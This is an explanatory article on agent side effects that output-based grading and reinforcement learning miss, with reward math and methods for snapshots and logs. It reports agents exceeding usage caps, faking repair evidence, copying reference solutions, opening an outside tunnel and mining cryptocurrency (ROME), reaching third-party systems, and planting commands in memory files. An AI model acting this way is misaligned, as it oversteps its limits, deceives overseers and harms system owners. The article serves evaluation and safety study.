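# Side effects of AI computation that grading the output does not catch

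## What a grade covers and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that reads a task, then repeatedly calls tools and reads their results until it finishes. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format and ordinary software executes, for instance to run a command, open a web page or change a database record. The trace of a run is the ordered record of the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. Developers score runs to compare agents and to train them. The score usually comes from a small part of the run, called the output, such as an answer, a code patch or a few named fields in a database.

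Besides producing its output, a run writes files, opens network connections, uses processor time and starts other programs. An effect is any change or signal that a run causes outside the model's own calculation, whether or not anybody grades it. All the effects of one run together are its effect footprint. The footprint often includes the output itself (a patch is a change to files). The problem is the rest of the footprint, which doesn't affect a score computed from the output.

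In an invented example, a Python date library rejects 29 February, and its maintainer gives an agent a copy of the code, a command line and the bug report. The agent changes six lines in one file, the tests pass, and the run counts as a success. But the agent's work also had effects that don't appear in those six lines. It installed fourteen packages to run the test suite, three of them unused, and the package manager cached 900 megabytes of downloads. A small web server that the agent started to view the library's documentation is still running.

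The packages installed on a machine can differ from the ones a program declares or uses. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) compares three lists for software that coding agents write: the packages the project declares, the packages that end up on the machine, and the packages the program uses, identified from a log of its system calls. Packages that are installed but unused are "bloat", and three of the fourteen would count as bloat.

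A verifier is a program that decides whether a run succeeded, and for coding tasks it is normally a test suite. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark of real GitHub issues and their fixes. According to SWE-bench's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the evaluation sets up a fresh container (an isolated set of files and processes), applies the model's patch there and runs the repository's tests. For each task, a developer submits only the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch, so the web server cannot affect the grade. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on AI infrastructure code, also replaces the test directory before grading, so an agent gains nothing by editing the tests. The machine on which the agent worked still does not affect the score, although *InfraDev* keeps the full trace of every run for failure analysis.

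An agent's behaviour can change a good deal while its score barely moves. *CatchBench* (2026) cites an audit that compared runs of 49 software tasks with and without an added "skill" for the agent. The audit recorded 522 behavioural effects, while the pass rate changed by 0.3 points. The 522 is not a count of side effects, because a difference in behaviour may leave nothing changed on the machine. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), an outdated line in a project's instructions led agents to use a test command that ran no tests but appeared to succeed, and the researchers detected no difference in task success.

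### The score as a function

Reinforcement learning uses the same verdict to train the model. The model attempts each task many times, the verifier scores every attempt, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring runs more probable. When the score comes from a program rather than a learned model of human ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1 with first scaling up the method in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 with making it public in 2025.

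Write $y$ for the output and $e$ for the effect footprint. A model with parameters $\theta$, at work in some environment, produces each pair $(y, e)$ with some probability. An output-based objective is the expected value of a score that depends on $y$ alone:

$$J_{\text{out}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_{y} P_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

The footprint has dropped out. Two runs that end in the same six lines get the same $r$, even if one left a clean machine and the other left a server running. The alternative is a score that depends on both:

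$$J_{\text{eff}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(y, e)] = \sum_{y,e} P_\theta(y, e)\, r(y, e)$$

A simple version is $r(y,e) = r(y)\cdot c(e)$, where $c(e)$ is 1 if the task permitted every effect in $e$ and 0 otherwise. The hard parts are measuring $e$ and deciding what the task permitted.

Published notation can hide which of the two objectives a method uses. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) writes its objective as an expected reward $R(y)$, where $y$ is the entire sequence of actions and observations. Although this notation suggests a score for the whole run, the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one, so $R$ would stay the same if everything else in the sequence changed. Anyone reading a training setup needs to find out which parts of a run can change the reward, and the notation alone does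 not show this.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a working case of $r(y,e)$. Their sandbox, Thinkingbox, has agents serve simulated customers and employees with business software: refunds, bookings, insurance claims. After each run it computes

$$e = \Delta_x(s_0, s_T, \rho)$$

where $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the states before and after, $\rho$ is the record of the run, and $\Delta_x$ is an extraction program specific to task $x$. A set of checks, each returning 0 or 1, then examines the final state, the extracted effects and sometimes the agent's reply. The verdict is the product of the checks, so one failure sinks the run, and that product also supplies the training reward. In a refund task the checks require the right order state and also that no unrelated customer or item changed. The $e$ in this formula is still narrower than a full footprint, since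 it holds what the extractor recovers from the business systems and the run's record. An oversized cache on the host would not appear in it.

Of the eleven earlier benchmarks in the comparison by Li and colleagues, only AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, gets full credit for side-effect checks. Three get partial credit, and SWE-bench gets none. Even AppWorld's checks can still miss side effects. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) found an AppWorld task whose tests pass a run that sends the same payment request twice.

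### The requested change, and nothing else

A correct run makes the requested change and changes nothing else. The first requirement is called the postcondition and the second the frame condition. For the date library, the postcondition is that the parser accepts 29 February in leap years, which a few lines of test code can check. The frame condition is harder to check this way because it covers a very long list of other things the run could have changed.

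This difficulty is older than language models. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic so that a computer could reason about plans. To prove that one person could get another on the telephone, they had to add a premise that somebody who owns a telephone still owns it after looking up a number. With $n$ actions and $m$ facts that might change, they might have to write $mn$ such premises. They called this the frame problem. One solution they considered was listing what each action changes and assuming that everything else stays the same.

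Software engineers ran into the same problem when they specified procedures by what must hold before and after each call. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *"And nothing else"*, pointed out that they could not state that a procedure "changes nothing else". Their remedy borrows an idea from AI called explanation closure. For each thing that can change, the specification lists the operations that could change it, so a change without one of those operations contradicts the specification.

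A person who writes a specification may presume that nothing else changes, but a grader has to check. *Agent-Diff* (2026) does this for office software with a state diff, which compares the databases before and after the run and lists each inserted, deleted and updated entry. Every change on the list must either match something the task called for or be in a field the task author chose to ignore, such as an automatic timestamp. The rule works well where all the state is stored in known tables. On the machine with the date library, however, a single package installation may write hundreds of files that no task author has thought about.

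Coding benchmarks include part of a frame condition, a specification of what must stay unchanged. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution in SWE-bench Verified passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the existing ones. The existing tests protect the code's behaviour where they cover it, but no equivalent check protects the agent's machine.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the issue into machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, under the name "negative side effects". Their example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but penalizing every possible disruption may not be feasible. They wrote that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" about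 the rest, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. A footnote links this to the frame problem.

They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may reflect what people want. This seems right for vases but less clear for software work, where most maintainers would be happy for an agent to install the packages the tests need. A frame condition that forbade every other change would fail many honest runs, so a usable one has to state which extra effects are acceptable.

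### Answer, final state, trace and host telemetry

What a grader can check depends on what it reads. In the table below, host telemetry means records that the machine or network keeps independently of the agent, such as process, firewall and resource logs.

| Evidence | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The final message or patch | Everything done on the way, and whether a claim in the message is true |
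| Final state | Files, records and settings after the run | Changes made and then undone, data sent elsewhere, anything outside the comparison |
| Trace | Messages, tool calls and results | Programs that a command set off, and events after the run ends |
| Host telemetry | Processes, connections, disk and processor use | The request behind an action, and what a remote service did with the data |

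The best-known weakness is in grading the answer. In Anthropic's example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight, but what matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent can also reach a right answer in the wrong way. *GroundEval* (2026) is a test framework for cases in which an agent reaches a correct or plausible answer using evidence that access rules or time limits forbid it to use.

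The final state settles the question of the flight, but it covers only one moment. Suppose the agent in the coding task had written some of the maintainer's settings to a temporary file, sent the file to an outside address and deleted it. Comparing the disk before and after would show no difference, even though the settings had been leaked. A final-state score also misses failed attempts. In one run in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent tried to resolve a permission request under the wrong name, the system refused, and the stored state did not change. As the paper puts it, "A requested action is not a committed effect," so a grader that counted every tool call in the trace as a completed write would make the opposite mistake and record changes that never happened.

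The trace shows what happened during the run, but only at the level of tool calls. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, point out that a single shell command can escape the tools that log an agent's prompts and tool choices, because the programs it starts run outside what those tools log. The trace of the date-library run has one line for the command that installed the packages and one for the command that started the server. It may not show what the installation scripts did or that the server kept running after the run ended. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) makes the general point that an ordinary trajectory may record a request but not its outcome. An evaluation ends when the evaluator stops asking for actions, but anything already started may continue. The next run on the same machine may then fail for a reason unrelated to its own work, because the server still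 occupies its network port.

Host telemetry would show the server as a live process and the downloads as connections. It can also be the first thing to reveal trouble, as with the firewall alerts that *Let It Flow* (2025) describes from the training of the ROME model. But it doesn't record why an agent acted. Zheng and colleagues observe that a system-level monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing something malicious. Delayed effects are also hard to attribute to an agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes effects that an agent stores in a file and that an unrelated process, such as the system's job scheduler, triggers hours after the agent has exited. A monitor that follows only the agent's own processes misses these effects, and the application's log ends with the step that created the file.

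Some evaluators therefore link the record of each request to the record of its effects. *AgentCanary* (2026) attaches process events, file changes and network activity to each tool call. Checking the frame condition requires a record like this, because the final state alone cannot rule out actions that were later undone.

### Misuse, tampering and wrong answers that pass

Unscored effects are easy to confuse with other failures that need different remedies. One is misuse, where the user asks for something harmful. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets, separates the two by what the user requested. In its cases, the user asks for something ordinary, and the agent goes beyond the request while trying to help. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not address this, because requests like the bug report about 29 February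 are harmless.

Tampering with the grader is another. The agent might edit the failing test so that it passes, and *InfraDev*'s fresh test directory is a defence against exactly that. It does nothing about a stray server, and Abrich makes the same observation about the duplicate payment request: isolating the verifier does not help, because the extra write never touches the verifier. A practical way to tell the two apart is to remove the suspect step, keep the output fixed and grade again. If the agent had edited the test, restoring it would lower the score. Stopping the server changes nothing, which is also why audits that search for suspicious gains in score pass over effects like this one. (The packages may well have helped the agent find the fix. That bears on how likely the six lines were, and not on what they scored.)

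Wrong answers can also pass. Suppose the six lines accept 29 February in every year divisible by four. They would then accept it in 1900, which was not a leap year, and the maintainer's tests might never try that date. Verifiers commonly fail on the postcondition in this way. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* cites work in which strengthened tests rejected about one in five patches from top agents that the original tests had accepted. More tests of the patch would narrow that gap, but no number of them would detect the web server, because they would run in a fresh container.

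## Whether training encourages effects it does not score

Suppose the agent can repair the date library in two ways. It can work with the packages the project declares, in which case its patch passes the tests 80% of the time. Or it can first upgrade packages for the whole machine, which may break the maintainer's other projects. Its patch then passes 84% of the time, because the newer tools print clearer error messages. The score does not measure the upgrade, and the same six-line patch earns the same score either way. Training still favours the upgrade, because it makes a passing patch slightly more likely.

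How training acts on an effect depends on whether runs with the effect score higher, the same or lower on average compared with runs without it. Regrading the same patch, which is the test for tampering, would not show which case applies.

### Effects that come with higher reward

Policy-gradient methods adjust a model's parameters so that its expected reward rises. The team behind *Let It Flow* starts from one of the simplest, REINFORCE, whose gradient is

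$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole run, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the model produces it. In practice, the trainer samples some runs. For each one, it shifts the parameters in the direction that makes that run more probable, by an amount proportional to the run's reward.

For the date library, let a single number $z$ control the choice of route, so that the agent upgrades the machine's packages with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The larger $z$ is, the stronger the preference for the upgrade. The expected reward is

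$$J = 0.80\,(1-p) + 0.84\,p = 0.80 + 0.04\,p$$

and since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = 0.04\;p(1-p)$$

Each training step raises the preference in proportion to this quantity. For any other pair of routes, 0.04 is replaced by $\Delta$, the average reward with the effect minus the average reward without it. A positive $\Delta$ strengthens the preference, a negative $\Delta$ weakens it, and a $\Delta$ of zero leaves it unchanged on average.

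The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the early stages slow. At $p = 0.5$ the gradient is 0.01, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.0004. With a constant step size, nearly half of the training steps needed to go from 1% to 50% are spent going from 1% to 2%. An effect can therefore stay close to its original rate for a long time and then spread fairly quickly, and someone who inspects a few runs early in training will probably miss it. At exactly $p = 0$ the gradient is zero, because training can only reinforce what the model sometimes does.

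Shen (2026) tested the case of positive $\Delta$ directly in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. Shen built tasks that an agent can complete within the stated rules, but where breaking the rules can earn a higher reward than any compliant run. In one family of tasks, the agent finishes computing jobs with local processing and an outside service, and the instructions cap its use of the service. Calls beyond the cap produce real additional work, so the reward accurately measures what it is meant to measure. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on task reward alone. Verified work increased both where the agent had full authorization and where the cap applied. Under the cap, violations that earned a higher reward than any compliant run also rose sharply.

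Even when only a quarter of the tasks in the training mixture contained the conflict, the rate of profitable violations on an API task reached 97.9% after 128 updates. In a second family of tasks, the agent had to repair software and publish evidence that it worked. The reported score approached its maximum while actual repair declined, which is closer to tampering. The service calls are harder for reward designers to deal with, because a better measure of useful work would not have removed the incentive.

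Shen also found violations after training on tasks where the original model had shown none. The formula allows no growth from zero, but the original model may have broken the rules too rarely for the violations to show up in the sample (one such comparison used 36 attempts on nine cases). Alternatively, the violations may have spread from other tasks. A real model uses the same weights for all choices, not a separate $z$ for each, so an update that favours exceeding one limit can make the model more likely to exceed another. Shen did observe violations transferring to new tasks.

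These tasks were designed so that violations increase reward. They show what training does when $\Delta$ is positive, but not how often it is positive in ordinary training data. It certainly is sometimes. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that during coding-agent training, agents obtained the reference source code instead of solving the problem, and that the developers restricted file and network access in response.

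### Effects that make no difference to the reward

The web server that the agent left running probably did nothing for the patch either way. Let $x$ be 1 for runs that leave a server running and 0 for the others, and let $z$ now control that choice. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to $z$ is $x - p$. If the reward is independent of $x$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,(x-p)] = \mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}[x-p] = 0$$

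because $x$ equals $p$ on average. A successful run with the server pushes the habit up, successful runs without it push the habit down, and the two cancel.

They cancel only on average, though. Many current methods sample a group of runs for the same task and give each run an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean. (Often they also divide by the group's standard deviation, which would turn the 0.04 in the two-route example into roughly 0.1.) Suppose six of eight runs pass, so each pass has an advantage of +0.25 and each failure −0.75, and two of the eight left a server behind. If both of those runs passed, the net push on the habit of leaving servers behind is +0.5. If one passed and one failed, it is −0.5, and if both failed, it is −1.5. Weighted by how often each combination occurs by chance, these come to exactly zero, but the most likely outcome is that both passed, which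 slightly reinforces the useless habit.

Over many groups the preference $z$ wanders at random. The steps are smaller when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so a habit that has drifted to an extreme tends to stay there, with nothing in the reward to pull it back. The noise also hides real incentives. For small updates, the systematic push overtakes one standard deviation of the noise after about

$$n = \frac{v}{\Delta^2\,p(1-p)}$$

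runs, where $v$ is the variance of the reward, here about 0.15. For the package upgrade with its four-point advantage, that is a little under 400 runs if the agent upgrades half the time, and about 10,000 if it upgrades 1% of the time. A developer who sees a rare effect become more frequent over a few thousand runs can't tell from that alone whether the reward favours it.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a scientific agent model, describes this kind of stray credit in practice. When a session eventually succeeds, a reward for the outcome alone can reinforce malformed outputs, repeated tool calls and unnecessary recovery attempts that happened on the way. The training algorithm in *Let It Flow* spreads credit in a similar manner. It divides a run into chunks that typically end in a tool call, and gives chunk $k$ the return

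$$G_k = \gamma^{\Delta(j,k)} R_{\text{final}}$$

where $\Delta(j,k)$ is the number of chunks between $c_k$ and a later chunk $c_j$ (a count, unrelated to the reward gap above) and $\gamma$ is at most 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, chunks close to the successful end get more credit than early ones. The weighting depends on when a tool call happened, and it gives a pointless call the same credit as a useful one made at the same point.

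In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that somebody has just refused. They call these rules outcome-neutral because breaking them doesn't determine whether the task succeeds. They point out that if every run in a group passes, or every run fails, all the advantages are zero and the group produces no update. Training on that group therefore can't teach the rule, even if some runs followed it and others broke it. In their simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on outcomes learned to do the work but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

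On TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands in containers, the outcome-trained model averaged 3.71 harmful actions per episode. A model trained with an added penalty averaged 0.66, and the difference in task success was within the noise. This is good evidence that outcome-only training left the harmful actions in place, but it doesn't establish that such training increased them, because both models were trained. Li and Shi also write that breaking rules of this kind often raises apparent success, which is hard to reconcile with calling the violations neutral. Violations probably raise apparent success in some cases and have no effect in others. Phoning someone outside business hours, for example, may settle one dispute sooner and make no difference to the next, so the same rule can have a different $\Delta$ from task to task.

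### Effects that cost reward

When an effect makes success less likely, training discourages it. The push is again proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it weakens as the effect becomes rare, which makes the last few occurrences the hardest to remove. In a light check of evaluation runs, *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents for command-line work, found an example that persisted after reinforcement learning. The agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files under the same names and wrote the results by hand, and the run scored 0.

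That zero came from an evaluation, so it did not change the model. In training, it would have counted against the deletion and also against every sensible step in the same run. The deletion lowered the score only because the task needed those documents. If the agent had deleted an unrelated folder instead, the score would probably not have been affected.

A developer can find out which case applies by recording whether the effect occurred in each training run. For a group of runs on the same task, adding up the advantages of the runs with the effect gives the group's direct push on that effect (+0.5, −0.5 or −1.5 in the example of eight). The average of this sum over many groups estimates whether training encourages or discourages the effect. Comparing the pass rates of runs with and without the effect across different tasks can mislead. Agents may install more packages on hard tasks, which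 they also fail more often, so installing packages would then seem to lower the pass rate even if it helped.

### Consequences inside the calculation and outside it

Running a model also has physical effects: it takes time, draws power and moves charge around in memory chips. In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, asked whether training could encourage a model to exploit such effects. He considered a model trained only to guess data that already exists, such as the next word of an old text. Because the answer is fixed before the model guesses, the model gains nothing by changing the world to make its guess come true.

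Byrnes distinguished two kinds of consequences of each step in a calculation. Some stay inside the algorithm, as when one number feeds into the next, and would be the same on a computer sealed off from everything else. Others pass through the physical world. Every step has both kinds, so the test is whether the physical consequences help explain why the step is there. The flap of a butterfly's wings may contribute to a distant tornado, but the tornado doesn't help explain why the butterfly flapped.

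The hard case is a calculation that interferes with its own score. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $f(\theta)$ the nominal loss, which is the error the training program is supposed to compute, and $F(\theta)$ the number that ends up in memory. The two are almost always equal. But there may be weights for which just running the model disturbs the hardware and corrupts the stored value, so that $f(\theta)$ is 2.0, say, and $F(\theta)$ is 0.

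Whether training would exploit this depends on how it finds improvements. One method changes a weight slightly, runs the model again and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{F(\theta + \varepsilon e_i) - F(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $e_i$ picks out weight $i$. This is trial and error on what the computer really did. If a change brings the model nearer to corrupting its loss in its own favour, the measured loss falls and training keeps the change. Backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks, instead applies the chain rule to the operations in the program. It computes $\nabla f$, and the corruption doesn't appear in $\nabla f$ because it is not one of those operations. A model that stumbled on the trick would be as likely to lose it as to keep it. Byrnes conceded that a hardware fault could also upset the gradient calculation, but he saw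 no reason for training to go on and search for more reliable versions of the fault.

Byrnes called part of this a low-confidence hunch, and a reader raised an objection that doesn't depend on incentives. Training may arrive at a model because it is simple, whether or not anything selected it for its effects on the world. If the simplest model that guesses well also happens to pursue something in the world, the lack of an incentive would not prevent that. Byrnes answered that this was plausible for a robot that runs a factory. The robot has to plan in the real world, so the simplest successful model might be a planner with a very simple goal. He thought a model that only guesses fixed data needs no such planning, and he expected one without it to be simpler and just as accurate. The reader doubted that planning is a separate part that a model can leave out, because a model that can predict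 and search may already be able to plan. Byrnes disagreed, though without great certainty, and they did not settle the question.

Byrnes's reply does not apply to language-model agents. An agent that installs software, reads error messages and changes its approach is already planning in the world, like the factory robot.

Agents also lose most of the protection that backpropagation gives. The probability of a run is a product of the model's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum:

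$$\log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \log P_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's action at step $t$, $h_t$ is the history up to then and $o_t$ is what the environment returns. The second sum doesn't contain $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the first sum inside the model. The world's contribution is a single measured number, $R(\tau)$, which multiplies that gradient. The trainer has no formula for how the actions led to that number. The update is the same whether an action raised it by fixing the bug, upgrading the machine's packages or altering the verifier's records. In Byrnes's terms, $R$ is of the same kind as $F$.

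A small part of the protection remains. Suppose the reward also depends on the calculation directly, for instance because some weights make the computer run more slowly and the tests then time out. The full gradient would be

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tau,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R(\tau,\theta)]$$

and policy-gradient training leaves out the second term. It credits the sampled words and tool calls, and a physical by-product of the arithmetic gets credit only if it goes along with particular words. Developers bring the missing term back in when they train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, since that is trial and error on whole models.

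### The ROME incident

The best-known report of unscored effects during agent training is in *Let It Flow*, the paper on Alibaba's ROME model. The reward was positive only when a run passed all its unit tests, and the training curves showed no sign of a problem. The team first learned of one when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from their training servers. The alerts included attempts to probe or reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

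The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network rule or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, at no regular time. The researchers then matched the firewall's timestamps against system telemetry and reinforcement learning traces. The outbound traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and executed code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it. In one episode the agent had opened a tunnel to an external address, which could have given someone outside remote access. The team also found that graphics processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. The task prompts included no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

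The team described the behaviours as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". In response, it went back through the logs of the whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It collected, bought and synthesized scenarios for each group. A red-teaming system then planted hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks through the prompt, the code repository or the tools. One type of task, for example, nudges an agent that is editing code towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. Finally, the team produced model runs that avoid these hazards, for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model, but the team's own account of the incident describes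 only the new data.

The detection is fairly convincing because two independent sets of records agreed on the timing, but the paper is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning encourages. It doesn't report how many episodes were involved or the total number of episodes, so we can't calculate a rate. It doesn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, or training with different rewards. It also doesn't report whether the runs with mining passed their tests more or less often than the others, which would give the sign of $\Delta$. Mining doesn't obviously help a patch pass unit tests, and it could hurt by taking up processors. Of the three cases, the most likely is therefore that reward neither caused nor removed the effect, but that is a guess. It is also unclear whether the new data worked, because the paper's evaluations cover tool use, general agent tasks and terminal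 work but don't measure the violations.

Even the stage at which this happened is uncertain. The team mentions traces from reinforcement learning, but its account appears in the part of the paper on preparing data and begins "When rolling out the instances for the trajectory". In the same part, the team explains that it generated trajectories by running several agent frameworks with different language models. If the incidents came from that work, another model may have been responsible, and ROME's reward could not have caused them. Press accounts also conflict. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) says the behaviour occurred during training, while Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says it did not. Live Science also presents the mining as a way to achieve a high score, though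 the paper offers no evidence for this, and suggests that the idea could have come from training data. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded when Axios asked for comment.

A more sceptical reading, from the discussion under *sfv's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, is that the agent may simply have installed a malicious software package. An agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud would have little use for a tunnel to the outside, but one would be very useful to an outside attacker who wanted to look around and mine cryptocurrency. The published evidence doesn't rule this out. In that case, a trace would show the agent running an installation command just before the suspicious traffic, which fits the team's statement that the agent started the steps that led to it. Records of which program opened each connection, and where that program came from, could settle the question,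 but the paper doesn't include any.

The link to reward is easier to see in a later incident, in which OpenAI's agents reached third-party systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Shen describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, so reaching those systems could have raised their scores. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that OpenAI's timeline begins with a training run and that OpenAI mentions a reward signal in its video. He suspects that the incident arose while OpenAI was rewarding a new model for completing cybersecurity tasks, before it had added safety behaviour, though he admits he knows little about how such training works in practice. If he is right, this effect had a positive $\Delta$, and more training of the same kind would have made it more common.

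## Recording everything a run did

The ROME paper has no record linking each connection to the program that opened it, and nobody can produce one now. Much of the evidence about a run is short-lived. A process that exits may leave nothing on the disk, and many test harnesses delete the whole environment once they have a score. Recording therefore has to start before the agent does:

1. List the channels through which the run could affect anything.
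2. Take a snapshot of every channel that stores something.
3. Log events while the agent works, from outside the agent.
4. Take a second snapshot before anything cleans up, and compare it with the first.
5. Match the changes and logged events to the agent's tool calls, by time and by process.

### What a run can affect

| Channel | Where the evidence is | How long the effect lasts | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
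| Files and databases | Snapshots before and after; the database's change log | Until something overwrites it | Usually possible with a copy from before the run |
| Agent memory kept between sessions | Memory and instruction files, or the provider's store | Through every later session that loads it | Deleting the entry is easy, but later sessions may already have acted on it |
| Processes | Process log; list of running processes afterwards | Until they exit or the machine restarts; scheduled jobs come back | Stopping them is easy, but their own effects remain |
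| Network traffic | Firewall, proxy or system-call log | Seconds for the connection, indefinitely for copied data | None for data already sent |
| Messages to people | Sent folder, chat history, mail server log | As long as the recipient keeps or remembers them | None, though a correction can follow |
| Calls to outside services | Tool-call log; the service's own audit log or bill | Depends on the service | Depends on what the service offers |

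Processor use and running time also belong on the list, but measuring them takes different instruments.

The reversal column needs to state the system's configuration and often a deadline. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran agents built on small open models on nine database systems. By default, Apache Cassandra copies a table before it is emptied or dropped, and those copies reversed every such loss in the study. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, after which the loss is permanent. PostgreSQL as shipped cannot undo a deletion once it has committed. Even a successful restore can be incomplete. On MySQL, restoring the application's databases left in place an administrator account that the mistake had created.

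Some changes have effects that remain after the change is technically reversed. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested agents on customer-service and IT-support databases. In one task, an agent may push a change request forward without the required approval. The database field is easy to reset, but the request will still have moved forward without approval.

When a run uses an outside service, the provider may hold both the evidence of what happened and the means of repairing the damage. Kaya and colleagues describe a February 2026 incident in which a coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database on Amazon's cloud, along with its automated snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

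### Memory as an effect on later runs

Agent memory is easy to leave out of the record because it often looks like part of the agent and not part of the world. But a note that one session saves can change what another session does. Bao and colleagues demonstrated this with AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that coding agents read when they start. One session added an instruction to run a certain command, and a later, independent session ran that command after receiving an ordinary request. Explaining what happened requires both traces, because the file write is in the first session's trace and the command, which the user never asked for, is in the second's.

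Memory can also be harmful without containing any command. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, moved the key requirements of four tasks from the prompt into the agent's memory. Qwen3.5-Plus then averaged 67.3 points. The average fell to 44.0 when the requirements were surrounded by irrelevant entries, and to 33.8 when they were surrounded by plausible but wrong rules. Four tasks and one model are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but a drop like this would be hard to trace to a note from last week. The snapshot should therefore include memory directories and instruction files, even when they lie outside the project. Unless a developer is studying memory, each run should also start with a clean copy of them, so that earlier runs don't affect it.

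### Snapshots and state diffs

A snapshot program can record files by going through the directories and storing a hash of each path and its contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Applications need their own queries. Liang and colleagues query calendar events for the next 30 days, the names of reminders, the titles of notes and counts of certain emails, mainly to check that a test environment starts out the same each time. These queries would miss some side effects, such as an agent rewriting the body of a note under the same title or adding an event six weeks ahead.

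For databases, *Agent-Diff* computes

$$\text{Inserts} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{Deletes} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}}$$

where $T$ is a table's contents and $\setminus$ removes the rows that the two versions share. If an agent changes a price from 10 to 12, the old row turns up among the deletes and the new one among the inserts. Each row has a primary key, an identifier that stays the same when other fields change, so matching on the key turns the pair into a single update. *Git4Data* (2026) builds snapshots and diffs into the database itself, with commands modelled on the version-control program Git. Its comparison keeps duplicate rows, so it would reveal a payment entered twice even in a table without identifiers.

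Copying everything can be quick. A full export of one of Khurdi's databases, with 18 tables and 10,633 rows, took 0.304 seconds. It also helps a lot, because agents often cause damage outside the fields that a verifier checks. On the task with the missing approval, three models caused damage in 20 runs. In 18 of those runs, the agent changed something other than the request's status, such as its description or closing notes, and the benchmark's verifier passed all 18.

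A snapshot of only part of the data can miss damage to the rest. Kaya and colleagues marked every fiftieth row as protected and based their main measure on whether those rows were still there after the run. In 19 of 612 runs of a task about a failing revenue report, the agent deleted production orders without touching a protected row, so the main measure recorded no loss.

A snapshot can also fail without any error message. The software that ran Khurdi's queries added a limit of 100 rows to any query that didn't set one. Two snapshots cut off at row 100 could match even if row 5,000 was missing, so the export now sets its own large limit and stops if a table reaches it. Khurdi also takes the final copy before the harness deletes the database, and a run without that copy gets no verdict. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes another failure, in which the evaluation program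 switches to a different database and later queries read the wrong one. The researchers prevent this by keeping the original connections open until they have read the final rows.

Snapshots still miss changes that a run undoes, like the temporary file of leaked settings. Catching these changes requires a log made during the run. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), one write that changes a value and a second that restores it leave an empty diff but two entries in an event log.

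### Logs made while the agent works

The tool-call log takes the least work to keep, because the agent's software already handles every call and only has to save the arguments, results and times. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, treats records at this level as detailed enough to enforce safety rules. A record for the whole run supports only a coarse audit, and records for individual tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) take the most resources to keep.

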